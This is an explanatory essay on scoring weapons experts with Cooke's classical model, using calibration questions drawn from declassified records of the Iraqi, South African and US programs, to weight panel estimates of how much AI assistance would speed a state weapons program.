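# Scoring weapons experts with calibration questions from declassified programs: Cooke's classical model and judgments of AI uplift

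## What a weapons panel is asked, and why its experts might be scored

Cooke's classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, is a method for combining several experts' judgments about quantities that nobody can yet measure. Each expert answers two sets of questions. The analyst knows the answers to the first set and uses them to score the experts. The scores determine how much weight each expert's judgments get on the second set, the questions the panel met to answer. Nobody appears to have published such an exercise with weapons scientists on artificial intelligence, so what follows describes a proposal and the practice it would depart from.

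Suppose a government agency convenes a dozen people who once worked in state weapons programs as scientists or managers, or who spent years inspecting the sites of such programs. The agency describes a state that has a capable civilian industry but no weapons program, and that decides to start one. It names a milestone, such as the day the program's leadership accepts its first dedicated facility as operational. Then it asks by what percentage AI assistance would shorten the time from decision to milestone, compared with the same program, staff and budget without AI. AI uplift is the change in what a program can achieve, or how fast, due to AI assistance, and this percentage is one measure of it. If the program would take ten years without AI and eight with it, the answer is 20 percent. An expert may also put some probability on an answer below zero, since a team that follows bad AI advice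 can lose time.

Nobody will ever learn the true figure. A government that runs such a program hides it, and even a complete archive, opened decades later, would show historians only the eight years the program took with AI. It would not show the ten years the program would have taken without AI, because no state runs its program twice. The agency also wants the estimate so that it can act on it, and if the controls it adopts succeed, the program will never reach its milestone.

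In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for risk models in general. Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. They argue that nobody can show a risk model is valid without checking it against outcomes, which are what the modelers hope to prevent. They add that as AI enters ordinary work in ways outsiders cannot see, data on attackers who did without it will become harder to find, and trials with recruited participants may be the only remaining way to estimate uplift. Such trials measure how volunteers perform on a set task, not what a state can do over ten years.

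### Seeds, percentiles and pooling

The agency's question about AI uplift is a target question. A seed question, also called a calibration question, comes from the experts' own field, but the analyst knows the answer (or soon will) and the experts do not. For former program scientists, a seed might ask how many months passed between a program's authorization and the opening of its main site, or how many people the program employed in its peak year. For inspectors, it might ask how many sites a team visited in a given twelve months. Declassified files and inspection reports would supply the answer, called the seed's true value. A seed doesn't work if an expert remembers the figure, which is a risk with people who were there.

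For each question, the experts give a 5th percentile, a 50th (the median) and a 95th. On the target question, an expert might answer 2, 12 and 40 percent, which means they see a 5 percent chance that AI would shorten the program by less than 2 percent, an even chance that the saving would be above or below 12 percent, and a 5 percent chance that it would be above 40 percent.

Seeds can test whether an expert uses percentiles this way. Over twenty seeds, about one true value should fall below the expert's 5th percentile, about one above the 95th, and the other eighteen in between, with half of them on each side of the median. Calibration is how closely the probabilities an expert states match the frequencies that result.

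Calibration differs from knowledge. A retired program manager might give medians close to the truth but ranges so narrow that nine of the twenty true values fall outside them. An inspector's medians might be further off, but her ranges miss only two. The manager knows more history, but the inspector has a better sense of how much she knows. Neither has the facts on AI uplift, so the agency arguably needs her ability more there. But a well-calibrated expert can still give ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke also scores how concentrated each expert's distributions are.

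The analyst combines a dozen distributions into one by averaging them. Suppose three experts put the chance of a saving above 30 percent at 2, 10 and 75 percent. With equal weights, the pooled chance is 29 percent, and 25 of those 29 points come from the third expert. If the experts' answers to the seed questions give them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the pooled chance drops to about 12 percent. With the first and third weights swapped, it rises to about 48 percent. The choice of weights alone could reasonably change what an agency decides to do.

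### How panels on AI misuse work now

In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, set out its procedure for questioning experts in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). SaferAI breaks a misuse scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. It estimates each parameter for a world without AI, then asks experts how the parameter would change if the attackers had an AI model of a given ability. It conveys that ability through a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The expert estimates the parameter assuming that a particular task is the hardest the model can solve more than nine times in ten. Experts do this for about five tasks per parameter, in rising order of difficulty.

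Murray and colleagues question experts using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and learn one another's answers in between. Each expert first makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons for it. The organizers collate the estimates and lead a discussion of the points on which the experts disagree most. Each expert then makes a second estimate, with no obligation to move toward the others, and the organizers combine the second estimates.

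Every estimate has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the expert's confidence, between 50 and 100 percent, that the interval contains the true value. The protocol's designers meant this sequence to reduce overconfidence. Seed questions could also test the stated confidence, since intervals given with 80 percent confidence should contain the true value about 80 percent of the time.

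The methodology does not include that test. Murray and colleagues prepare their experts with simple calibration exercises and advice on good forecasting, and they bring in experienced forecasters to probe the experts' reasoning during the discussion. They describe no seed questions whose results would affect an expert's weight. To combine the final answers, they run a simulation many times. In each run they pick one expert uniformly at random, take all the parameters from that person and compute the risk. Over many runs this amounts to equal weighting. Using one person's answers in each run preserves the connections that the expert sees between the parameters. Performance weights would preserve them too, because the analyst would only draw some experts more often than others.

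One experiment in the methodology is close to a seed question. The team sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review and warned him that some might be false. They had altered three, along with the written reasons for them, and he objected to all three. In one case they had raised a best estimate from 50 to 85 percent, and he proposed 60. In another they had cut it from 90 to 25, and he answered that he did not expect much of an obstacle at that step. So he read carefully, and his views were closer to the team's original figures than to the altered ones. But the originals were also estimates, based on source material that the team itself labeled weak, so the experiment did not compare his judgment with a known fact, as a seed question would.

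Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For the world without AI, they could draw on historical frequencies from government agencies, law enforcement and security vendors, and a specialist reviewed each model in full. They put only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, to a human Delphi panel. The labor involved is a likely reason, since Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. They have also experimented with AI models as stand-ins for experts. The simulated panel agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, and Jackson and colleagues take the divergence between the human groups as a sign that even the human baseline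 is uncertain. Equal weighting gives an analyst no way to judge which group deserves more trust.

Weapons are harder than cyberattacks in this respect. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to apply SaferAI's method to biological misuse but did not produce a numerical estimate. Their model multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm of a success. For cyberattacks, there are records relevant to all three. For biological attacks, they find that none of the three is observable, because there have been almost no sophisticated attempts in the modern era, nobody has seen a full sequence succeed, and the harm is hypothetical. They write that questioning experts can refine the estimates and put intervals around them, but that nothing can validate those estimates against attacks that have never happened.

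Anterola and colleagues did not convene a panel, and they chose the cyber figures in their paper themselves as illustrations. For future panels, they want biosecurity specialists, biodefense practitioners and people who know biological weapons, and they call calibration training especially important. Training may well improve an expert's percentiles, but without a test afterwards the analyst cannot tell whether it did, or for whom.

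How to weight weapons experts may soon be a practical question. According to Anterola and colleagues, a consortium led by the research organization FAR.AI is already working on eliciting judgments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the EU's AI Act, with SaferAI leading the risk modeling. The thresholds that AI companies have published for such risks mostly concern novices and small expert teams, and Anterola and colleagues consider state programs outside the scope of even the highest thresholds. The imagined agency asks about a state anyway, because state programs are what its panelists know.

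Weapons experts may know much less about AI than about weapons. Jackson and colleagues report that experts with deep knowledge of a risk domain are scarce and that those who also understand AI development are even scarcer, although the workshop's participants thought both kinds of knowledge were necessary for meaningful estimates. Murray and colleagues expect the overlap to be smaller in biology than in cybersecurity. This scarcity makes scoring more attractive but also more dangerous. On a panel of six, equal weights give a badly calibrated member a sixth of the influence. Scoring can reduce that member's weight, but if it excludes several members, the result may depend on only two people.

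Jackson and colleagues list ways to examine a risk model when outcomes are missing. An analyst can vary the inputs and see how much the result changes, check whether the most influential variables keep the same ranking, or compare parts of the model with controlled trials. Murray and colleagues hope to register forecasts of such trials in advance. These checks test the model and its outputs. Jackson and colleagues' research agenda includes the validity of simulated experts and the use of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on forecasting questions, but not the scoring of the human specialists who supply the numbers.

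### Weapons panels before AI

Researchers were questioning panels about weapons well before AI uplift became a concern. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) reported on a Delphi study of 59 experts. At the time, analyses of contested biological research were expected to cover laboratory safety, the chance that the research would yield a weapons agent, and the possibility that publication would make weapons easier to develop. Boddie and colleagues argued that judging the security risks first requires estimating how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security and how far legitimate research is open to misuse, a kind of assessment they described as "fraught with uncertainty."

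A large panel helps to show how widely informed opinion varies, but it does not show which members state their uncertainty well. Waiting to see what happens is a poor way to find out. Even when a judgment is about whether an event will happen within some period, one outcome is not enough to tell an expert who had good reason to say 20 percent from one who guessed it.

Some questions that such panels discuss have no true answer. The same team's second Delphi study, *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (Watson, Watson and colleagues, 2017), concerned research that the government conducts to understand biological threats. Its findings supported such research at the federal level, along with continued oversight, and pointed to a need for further discussion of which experiments should be off limits. No archive can settle which experiments those should be.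 A question about AI uplift does have a true answer, even though nobody will see it, so an expert can be more or less wrong about it.

Seed questions would show the agency how well each panelist's probabilities match known facts from the panelist's own field. But can an analyst draw enough of these questions from the histories of weapons programs, with documented answers that former insiders don't already know? And if the questions yield weights, should the agency trust those weights more than equal weights when the panel is judging AI's effect on a future program rather than facts about past ones?

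## How calibration, information and weights are computed

In a 1988 article, *Calibration and information in expert resolution*, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs proposed scoring experts on questions with known answers. Cooke's 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty* contains the full method and its proofs. Cooke and Goossens trace the name "classical model" to an analogy with classical hypothesis testing in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (2008). The analyst treats each expert's assessments as a hypothesis about where the true values will fall and measures how well the answers to the seed questions support it.

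### The calibration score

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a seed question into four bins, with stated probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.

For the seed about the months between a program's authorization and the opening of its main site, expert A might answer 24, 42 and 72, and expert B might answer 36, 42 and 48. If the true value in the files is 54 months, it falls in A's third bin and B's fourth. The analyst finds the bin for every seed and counts how many true values fall in each of an expert's bins.

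The next step compares the fractions in the bins, s, with the stated probabilities, p. The measure is the relative information of s with respect to p, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

I(s, p) is zero when the fractions s match the probabilities p exactly, and it grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to it. With N seeds, the test statistic is 2N × I(s, p).

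Suppose A's counts over ten seeds are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Each outer bin adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.0693, and each inner bin adds 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.0471. The four terms sum to 0.0444, and multiplying by 20 gives a statistic of 0.89. B's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. Each outer bin adds 0.5375 and each inner bin adds −0.1622, so the sum is 0.7507 and the statistic is 15.0.

If an expert's probabilities were right and the true values fell into the bins independently, the statistic would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (four bins, less one because the counts must add up to N). The calibration score is the probability that this distribution produces a value at least as large as the expert's. The score is 0.83 for A and 0.0018 for B. If B's probabilities were accurate, a mismatch at least this large would occur in about 18 of every 10,000 sets of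 ten seeds. The table adds three other sets of counts for comparison.

| | Lowest bin | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Highest bin | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected counts | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.0018 |
| Ranges catch all ten, medians balanced | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
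| Ranges catch all ten, medians always too high | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 0.0012 |
| A, with four medians exactly right | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |

An expert whose ranges contain every true value doesn't get the best score, because ranges meant to miss one time in ten should sometimes miss. Such an expert can score worse than B if their medians are all too high or all too low.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that 0.83 is the highest score anyone can get on ten seeds, because counts of 0.5 and 4.5 are impossible. A perfect score of 1 needs at least twenty seeds. The inspector described earlier, whose ranges missed two of twenty true values, would get it if one miss was on each side and the other eighteen values split evenly around her medians. The retired manager missed nine. With counts of, say, 4, 6, 5 and 5, he would score about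 0.0009. (Hanea and Nane put the score for B's counts on the order of 0.01, but the formula gives 0.0018.)

The chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation with so few seeds. Hanea and Nane simulated the statistic for an expert whose probabilities are accurate. Its distribution was far from chi-square with ten seeds, but hard to tell apart from it with 100. With ten seeds, no possible set of counts fits the stated probabilities better than A's, so an exact calculation would give A a p-value of 1, where the approximation gives 0.83. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) introduced a different test of statistical accuracy with an exact distribution. Assuming that the seeds are independent can cause larger errors. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that related seeds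 can make well-calibrated experts appear poorly calibrated, which matters if most of the seeds come from a few programs.

### What a low score means

A score near zero means that the seeds give little support to the expert's probabilities, not that the expert is ignorant. Five true values fell below B's medians and five above, and B's medians may have been closer to the truth than A's. The calibration score does not measure the distance between medians and true values, partly because a panel's seeds come in different units, and an error of six months cannot be averaged with an error of 400 staff.

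A distribution can be poorly calibrated and still have relatively accurate medians. In a study of Dutch office rents that Cooke and Goossens describe, only four of sixteen true values lay above the medians of the equally weighted distribution, so its calibration was weak. But its medians were slightly closer to the actual rents than those of the performance-weighted distribution.

Hanea and Nane constructed the case in the last row of the table. They took an expert with A's counts and changed four medians to equal the true values. The answers improved, but the calibration score fell from 0.83 to 0.39, because a true value equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it. A former program staff member on the panel who remembers an exact date and gives it as the median will likewise lose calibration, unless errors on the other seeds happen to offset the effect.

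Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the difference between 0.83 and 0.39. They regard any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good, and treat a difference as meaningful when one of the scores is below the threshold. Of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73 percent scored below 0.05.

### The information score

Cooke's second score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a reference distribution, usually a uniform one over a background range.

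To set the background range for a question, the analyst takes the interval from the lowest to the highest value among all the experts' percentiles and the true value, if it is known. The analyst then extends the interval at each end, usually by 10 percent of its length. This extension is called the overshoot. In the months example, if the lowest 5th percentile on the panel is 10 and the highest 95th is 110, the interval is 100 months long and the background range is 0 to 120.

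Within this range, the analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly inside each bin: 0.05 over the lowest, 0.45 over each of the middle two and 0.05 over the highest. This adds as little as possible to what the expert actually said. If rᵢ is the share of the background range that a bin covers, the information score on that question is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

A's bins are 24, 18, 30 and 48 months wide, or 0.20, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40 of the total, and A's information score is 0.59. B's bins are 36, 6, 6 and 72 months wide, and B's score is 1.76. Halving the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles adds roughly 0.6 to the score. B's distance is a quarter of A's, so B's score is about three times as high. An expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions.

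A wide range can have as high an information score as a narrow one. Hanea and Nane compare two answers on a scale from 0 to 100. An answer with 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14, and one with 15, 17 and 75 scores 1.15. The wider range scores as high because it puts 45 percent of the probability between 15 and 17. Answers about AI uplift could easily have this shape, with a small saving as the likely outcome and a long tail of larger ones.

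An expert's information score also depends on the other panelists' answers. Suppose another panelist answers the question about months with a 95th percentile of 210. The background range grows to 240 months and now starts at minus 10, which the analyst can trim by hand. Without the trim, A's score rises to 1.20 and B's to 2.40, so B's score is now twice A's instead of three times, although neither changed an answer. For the same reason, Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, warns against strict comparisons of information scores between studies.

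The analyst has to choose the background distribution. A log-uniform one, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the quantity, suits quantities that experts think about in orders of magnitude, such as budgets. Hanea and Nane recommend it when answers span more than four orders of magnitude. They also say the range for percentages can safely be 0 to 100, but that would be wrong for the agency's target question, where answers can fall below zero.

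### Why calibration dominates the weight

An expert's weight, before the analyst scales the weights to sum to one, is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score is at or above a cut-off, α:

w = calibration × information, if calibration ≥ α; otherwise w = 0

Suppose A's information score averages 0.6 over the ten seeds and B's averages 1.8. Without the cut-off, A's weight is proportional to 0.83 × 0.6, or 0.50, and B's to 0.0018 × 1.8, or 0.0032. B gets 0.65 percent of the total weight despite being three times as informative. B would need an information score of about 275 to match A, and the 322 experts in Hanea and Nane's sample all scored between 0.25 and 3.81.

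B has almost no effect on the pooled distribution. If A assigns a 5 percent chance to AI shortening the program by more than 30 percent, and B assigns a 60 percent chance, equal weighting gives 32.5 percent and performance weighting gives 5.4 percent. The agency would get the second figure even if B were the only panelist who had ever worked with an AI model, because the calculation doesn't take that experience into account.

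The imbalance between the scores is deliberate, because Cooke does not want experts to make up for poor calibration with very narrow ranges. He reports that information scores within a panel typically vary by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores vary over several orders of magnitude. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to an article in the International Journal of Forecasting, covers 49 panels from 2006 to 2019. The best and worst calibration scores within each of these panels generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, and only 140 of the 530 experts reach 0.05.

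The information score is logarithmic, so each halving of a range adds about the same small amount. The calibration score is a p-value, which falls almost exponentially as the test statistic grows. The statistic grows in proportion to the number of seeds if an expert keeps making the same kind of error. If B answered twenty seeds with the same fractions in each bin, the statistic would double to 30.0 and the calibration score would drop to about 0.0000014, while B's information score wouldn't change. Because the number of seeds has this effect, an analyst who compares calibration scores from two studies uses the smaller number in the formula for both.

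### Honesty and the cut-off

Cooke wanted weights that give experts no reason to misstate their beliefs, but many obvious ways of rewarding accuracy encourage them to do so. Suppose an expert's score is the probability he or she assigned to whatever happened. An expert who believes an event has a 60 percent chance, and says so, has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. The expert could raise that to 0.60 by claiming to be certain the event will happen. A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts get their highest expected score by stating their true beliefs, and only by doing so.

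The weights in the classical model have this property asymptotically, that is, in the limit as the number of seeds grows. Cooke and Goossens illustrate this with an expert who has given percentiles for a very large number of quantities and then learns how the scoring works. The expert may relabel the figures, for example as 10th and 90th percentiles instead of 5th and 95th. To maximize the expected weight, the expert would choose the labels that match his or her beliefs.

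Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves the result with a cut-off on the calibration score. As seed questions are added, experts who state their true beliefs can expect a chance of clearing any cut-off below 1 that does not shrink toward zero, while experts who state something else should expect their chance to shrink toward zero. Experts below the cut-off get zero weight, whatever their information score. Without a cut-off, an expert with a tiny calibration score would keep a little weight and could get more by narrowing the ranges.

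The proof requires a cut-off above zero but doesn't determine its value, so the analyst chooses it using the seeds. Only the experts' own calibration scores need to be tried, since moving the cut-off between two adjacent scores doesn't change which experts are included. On a panel of twelve, the analyst therefore compares at most twelve pooled distributions: one with everybody, one without the worst-calibrated expert, and so on down to the best-calibrated expert alone. Each pooled distribution has its own percentiles for every seed, so the analyst can score it like an expert. The cut-off whose pooled distribution has the highest product of calibration and information gives the optimized weights.

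This often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens review, the optimized distribution was a single expert's. They argue that "zero weight does not mean zero value", because other experts have already contributed what a zero-weight expert knows. Cooke adds that the cut-off measures how good a set of probabilities is and does not reject hypotheses, and that even experts with good scores can end up with no weight. The answers of zero-weight experts still help set the background range and show how much the result would change if the panel lost a member.

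The office-rent study shows how an expert with zero weight can still affect the result. One of its five experts, a portfolio manager with a calibration score of 0.33, received all the weight. A second manager scored 0.15 and a third 0.02. A mixture of the first and third would have outscored the first alone, but any cut-off low enough to include the third would also include the better-calibrated second. When Cooke and Goossens removed the second manager, that mixture became available, and the pooled distribution's combined score on the seeds rose from 0.28 to 0.51. The second manager had received no weight because the rule admits experts in order of calibration, so a zero weight does not always mean that other experts have already supplied that expert's knowledge.

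An analyst could avoid this by dropping the rule and searching for the weights that maximize the pooled score. Cooke has tried this on real data and found that the resulting weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did. A poorly calibrated expert can outweigh a good one, which would be hard to explain to a panel of retired officials and could encourage them to slant their answers. He accepts a lower pooled score so that the weights follow performance.

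The analyst rescales the weights to sum to one, so the weights don't show whether any expert did well. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts and every pooled distribution performed badly, and Cooke and Goossens could find no explanation beyond a small panel and bad luck. When even the best expert is very poorly calibrated, Hanea and Nane prefer equal weights to giving that expert all the weight.

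### Global and item weights

The weights so far are global, meaning that each expert has one weight, based on average information over the seeds, which applies to every question. Item weights replace that average with the expert's information score on each question, while the calibration score stays the same. An expert who knows little about a question can therefore give a wide range, which lowers their weight on that question and raises the other experts' weights.

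Item weights appeal to a weapons panel because they can give more influence to experts who also know AI. Suppose two former program scientists both have calibration scores of 0.5. One has followed AI closely and gives a narrow range for uplift, with an information score of 1.2, while the other gives a wide range that scores 0.3. Item weights would divide the influence 80 to 20. But the formula would give the same split if the narrow range came from overconfidence about AI, and the true value will never be known, so nobody can check which it was. Calibration is tested only on the seed questions, so a narrow range on the target question increases an expert's weight without any test of whether it is justified.

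Cooke accepts that item weights work only if experts can tell when they know less, and mentions anecdotal evidence that training experts improves the results. Hanea and Nane examined 74 studies and found that optimized item weights gave a more informative pooled distribution than global weights in 57 percent of cases, but a better-calibrated one in only 21 percent. Cooke and Goossens say that in practice analysts use global weights unless item weights perform markedly better.

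### Scoring sets of answers

Strictly proper scoring rules for single answers existed long before the classical model, and an analyst could simply add up such scores over the seed questions. Cooke thinks these rules are unsuitable because rewarding honesty is different from rewarding quality. His example is an expert who gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 coin tosses. Under the usual rules for single answers, the expert gets the same score for heads as for tails, so the total is the same after 50 heads as after 100. Yet 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against the expert's probabilities, and only a score for the whole set of answers can reflect that evidence.

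He makes a similar point about the continuous ranked probability score, which compares an expert's entire distribution with one true value. Suppose the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One expert spreads probability evenly from 0 to 0.7 and so treats 30 percent of what happens as impossible. Another spreads it evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and treats 60 percent as impossible. Their expected scores are identical because the second expert's sharper distribution makes up for the extra errors. The score is therefore a poor guide for an agency that wants to know how far to trust an expert's stated range.

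Critics object that the p-value itself is not a proper scoring rule. Calleo attributes this objection to Clemen (2008) and to Flandoli and colleagues (2011), along with the complaint that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seeds. The case of a single seed shows that the first objection is right. A true value in either middle bin gives a calibration score of 0.66, and one in an outer bin gives 0.11. An honest expert can therefore expect 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.11, or 0.61, while an expert who makes the range wide enough to always contain the true value gets 0.66 every time.

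With ten seeds, a more realistic number than one, an expert gains almost nothing by widening their ranges and does better by narrowing them. Averaged over all the ways that ten true values can fall, an honest and well-calibrated expert's calibration score is about 0.44. If the expert narrows the ranges so that they miss the true value one time in five instead of one in ten, the average drops to about 0.36, but the information score rises. For someone as informative as A whose beliefs follow a bell curve, the ranges shrink by 22 percent, and the expected product of the two scores rises by about a tenth. The theorem about honesty concerns the long run, so it doesn't rule out this gain with only ten seeds.

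I doubt that many panelists would exploit this, even though the analyst normally explains the scoring to them beforehand.

Most experts already give ranges that are too narrow, so narrowing them further would lower their weight. Only experts who were sure of being well calibrated could expect narrower ranges to raise their weight.

Luck is a bigger problem than gaming. When an expert's probabilities are accurate and the seeds are numerous, the calibration score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as with any p-value for a true hypothesis. Half the time, then, one of two perfectly calibrated experts will score at least double the other by chance. Because the weights are proportional to the scores, these differences affect the pooled distribution even if Hanea and Nane tell analysts not to take them seriously. The score is a good reason to trust A's ranges more than B's, but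 it is almost no reason to give an expert who scored 0.83 twice the weight of one who scored 0.39.

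## Which declassified records can supply known answers

The classical model treats every true value as exact. If an official history puts a program's staff at half the real number, an expert who knew the real number gets a lower calibration score. The analyst therefore has to know who produced each figure, what they based it on, and whether anyone with a reason to doubt it checked it.

Records that inspectors examined or seized generally deserve the most trust, followed in order by audited accounts, official estimates, and the recollections of people who took part. Most of the exceptions come from Iraq.

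### Records that inspectors examined

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and created UNSCOM to verify that it did. The United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) contains UNSCOM's accounts of its work up to January 1999. Iraq declared that it had imported 819 long-range missiles of one class. The supplier gave UNSCOM its own delivery data, including serial numbers, and UNSCOM had no evidence of a second supplier. The total is about as firm as a true value can be, because it doesn't depend on Iraq's word alone.

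The share of those missiles that inspectors verified depends on what counts as verification. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819, or 99.8 percent, were "effectively accounted for". But inspectors had watched the destruction of only 48 missiles and identified engine remains from 83 of the 85 that Iraq said it had destroyed by itself. Together these make 131, or 16 percent. For the other 686, which Iraq said it had used in wars, tests and training, UNSCOM relied on Iraqi documents, although independent sources corroborated many of the firings. Either percentage could answer a seed question about the share that inspectors "verified", so the question has to define that word.

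A later investigation by the Iraq Survey Group produced a slightly different count. The US defense secretary and the director of central intelligence commissioned the group after the 2003 invasion, and it worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to the CIA. An annex to its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) describes Iraqi documents that the UN had reportedly never seen. The documents list all 819 missiles by serial number and account for 816. The group considered the accounting still incomplete for two of the other three.

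The same annex gives reason to doubt the records behind the earlier figure. Iraq seems to have compiled its declaration about the missiles it destroyed from interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other witnesses, instead of by matching serial numbers. Iraq told the Security Council in a November 1997 letter, quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that it had carried out the destruction "entirely unrecorded". So a figure in an inspection report can rest partly on memory, although in this case UNSCOM also dug up the engines.

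UNSCOM's tables often use the totals that Iraq declared, and UNSCOM warned readers that it did not claim to have verified every one. It had learned to be careful in August 1995, when a senior Iraqi general left the country and Iraq handed over a large cache of documents. These showed that Iraq had seriously misled the inspectors for four years, and UNSCOM had to revise favorable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council. An analyst who took seed questions from UNSCOM's reports in 1994 could have scored experts against some wrong answers that no published source contradicted. The last report in a series is safer than the first, but for some programs even the last one lacks reliable answers. In 1999 UNSCOM still could not draw up a material balance for Iraq's biological program because it had no firm figures for what Iraq had made or destroyed.

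Even a genuine internal document can contain false figures. Imad Khadduri, a leading scientist in Iraq's nuclear program, claimed that the program's chief had greatly exaggerated output in progress reports to Saddam Hussein (Associated Press, 2003). Payrolls and dated orders are probably safer sources than progress reports because they aren't written to impress a leader.

Some inspection figures avoid these problems because they describe the inspectors' own work. UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, sorted the unresolved questions about Iraq into 29 groups. Nobody can dispute that number, though it depends as much on how the staff chose to sort the questions as on the state of Iraq's disarmament.

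### Audited accounts and official histories

South Africa decided in 1989 to end its nuclear weapons program, disclosed it in 1993, and invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check its account. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) includes a chronology that the inspection team compiled from official documents, program records and interviews. The prime minister approved a limited weapons program in 1974, and the program completed its first device in November 1979.

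That is five years from decision to milestone, but the starting date is debatable. A minister had already permitted secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, then meant for peaceful uses such as mining. The first device came eight years after that permission. An expert who gave a range of four to seven years would therefore be right only if the count starts at the later decision.

The team also audited transfers of weapons-grade material between the two organizations that ran the program, and concluded that all of it had come back. The IAEA found that nobody had kept transfer records for material that officials considered ordinary metal. Most of the classified documents no longer existed, because the president had ordered their destruction on 17 March 1993. Staff finished destroying them on 23 March, and the president told parliament about the program the next day.

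Kelley (2023), a former inspector who worked in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, reports in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the IAEA also lost its own inspection files. In the late 1990s it lost those on the day-to-day work in South Africa, and some of them were found in 2008 and shredded. An analyst who doubts a figure in the 1993 report may therefore have nothing more detailed to check it against. Kelley credits the program with seven devices, while the IAEA counts six completed ones and an unfinished seventh.

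The Manhattan Project, the wartime American nuclear program, left a large administrative record. OSTI, the technical information office of the US Department of Energy, lists several official histories, including a 1945 government report and a later volume from the Army's point of view. Gosling (2010) wrote a short history, *The Manhattan Project*, for the department. These official histories draw on overlapping files, so agreement between two of them on a number isn't independent confirmation.

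In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to give peak employment by contractors as 125,310, in June 1944. From a graph of everyone the contractors hired up to the end of 1946, he reads a total of about 610,000. Total hires were almost five times peak employment because people kept leaving. Turnover among construction workers at one large site averaged 20 percent a month. Wellerstein estimates that it took about 485,000 people to make the bombs, up to August 1945. All three numbers could answer the question in his title, so a seed question should specify peak employment or total hires.

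Total spending also depends on the end date. A reader of Wellerstein's article copied out the monthly expenditures from *The New World*, an official history by Hewlett and Anderson. They add up to $2.19 billion from August 1942 to December 1946, but only $1.75 billion through the end of August 1945. The copied months do add up to the printed total, but an analyst should still check the table against the book before using it.

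The main internal account of the US biological program, which President Nixon ended in 1969, is a history that the US Army (1977) wrote, classified and later released on request. The Army may have withheld some passages, since its release letter explains how to appeal. *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, by Franz, Parrott and Takafuji, is a shorter account, also by Army authors. Analysts can look in these histories for staffing, annual budgets and the dates when installations opened and closed, but they should confirm any figure that appears only in an Army account in a congressional or budget document.

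### Estimates and recollections

Inspectors' figures for the cost of an entire program are usually estimates. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program*, valued the equipment and personnel that Iraq deployed between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, the first estimate was about $5 billion and later ones doubled it. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Facilities* gives the same range, but only for Iraq's exploration of enrichment technologies. A range like this can serve as a true value only if none of an expert's percentiles falls inside it, and the analyst can't know that when writing the question.

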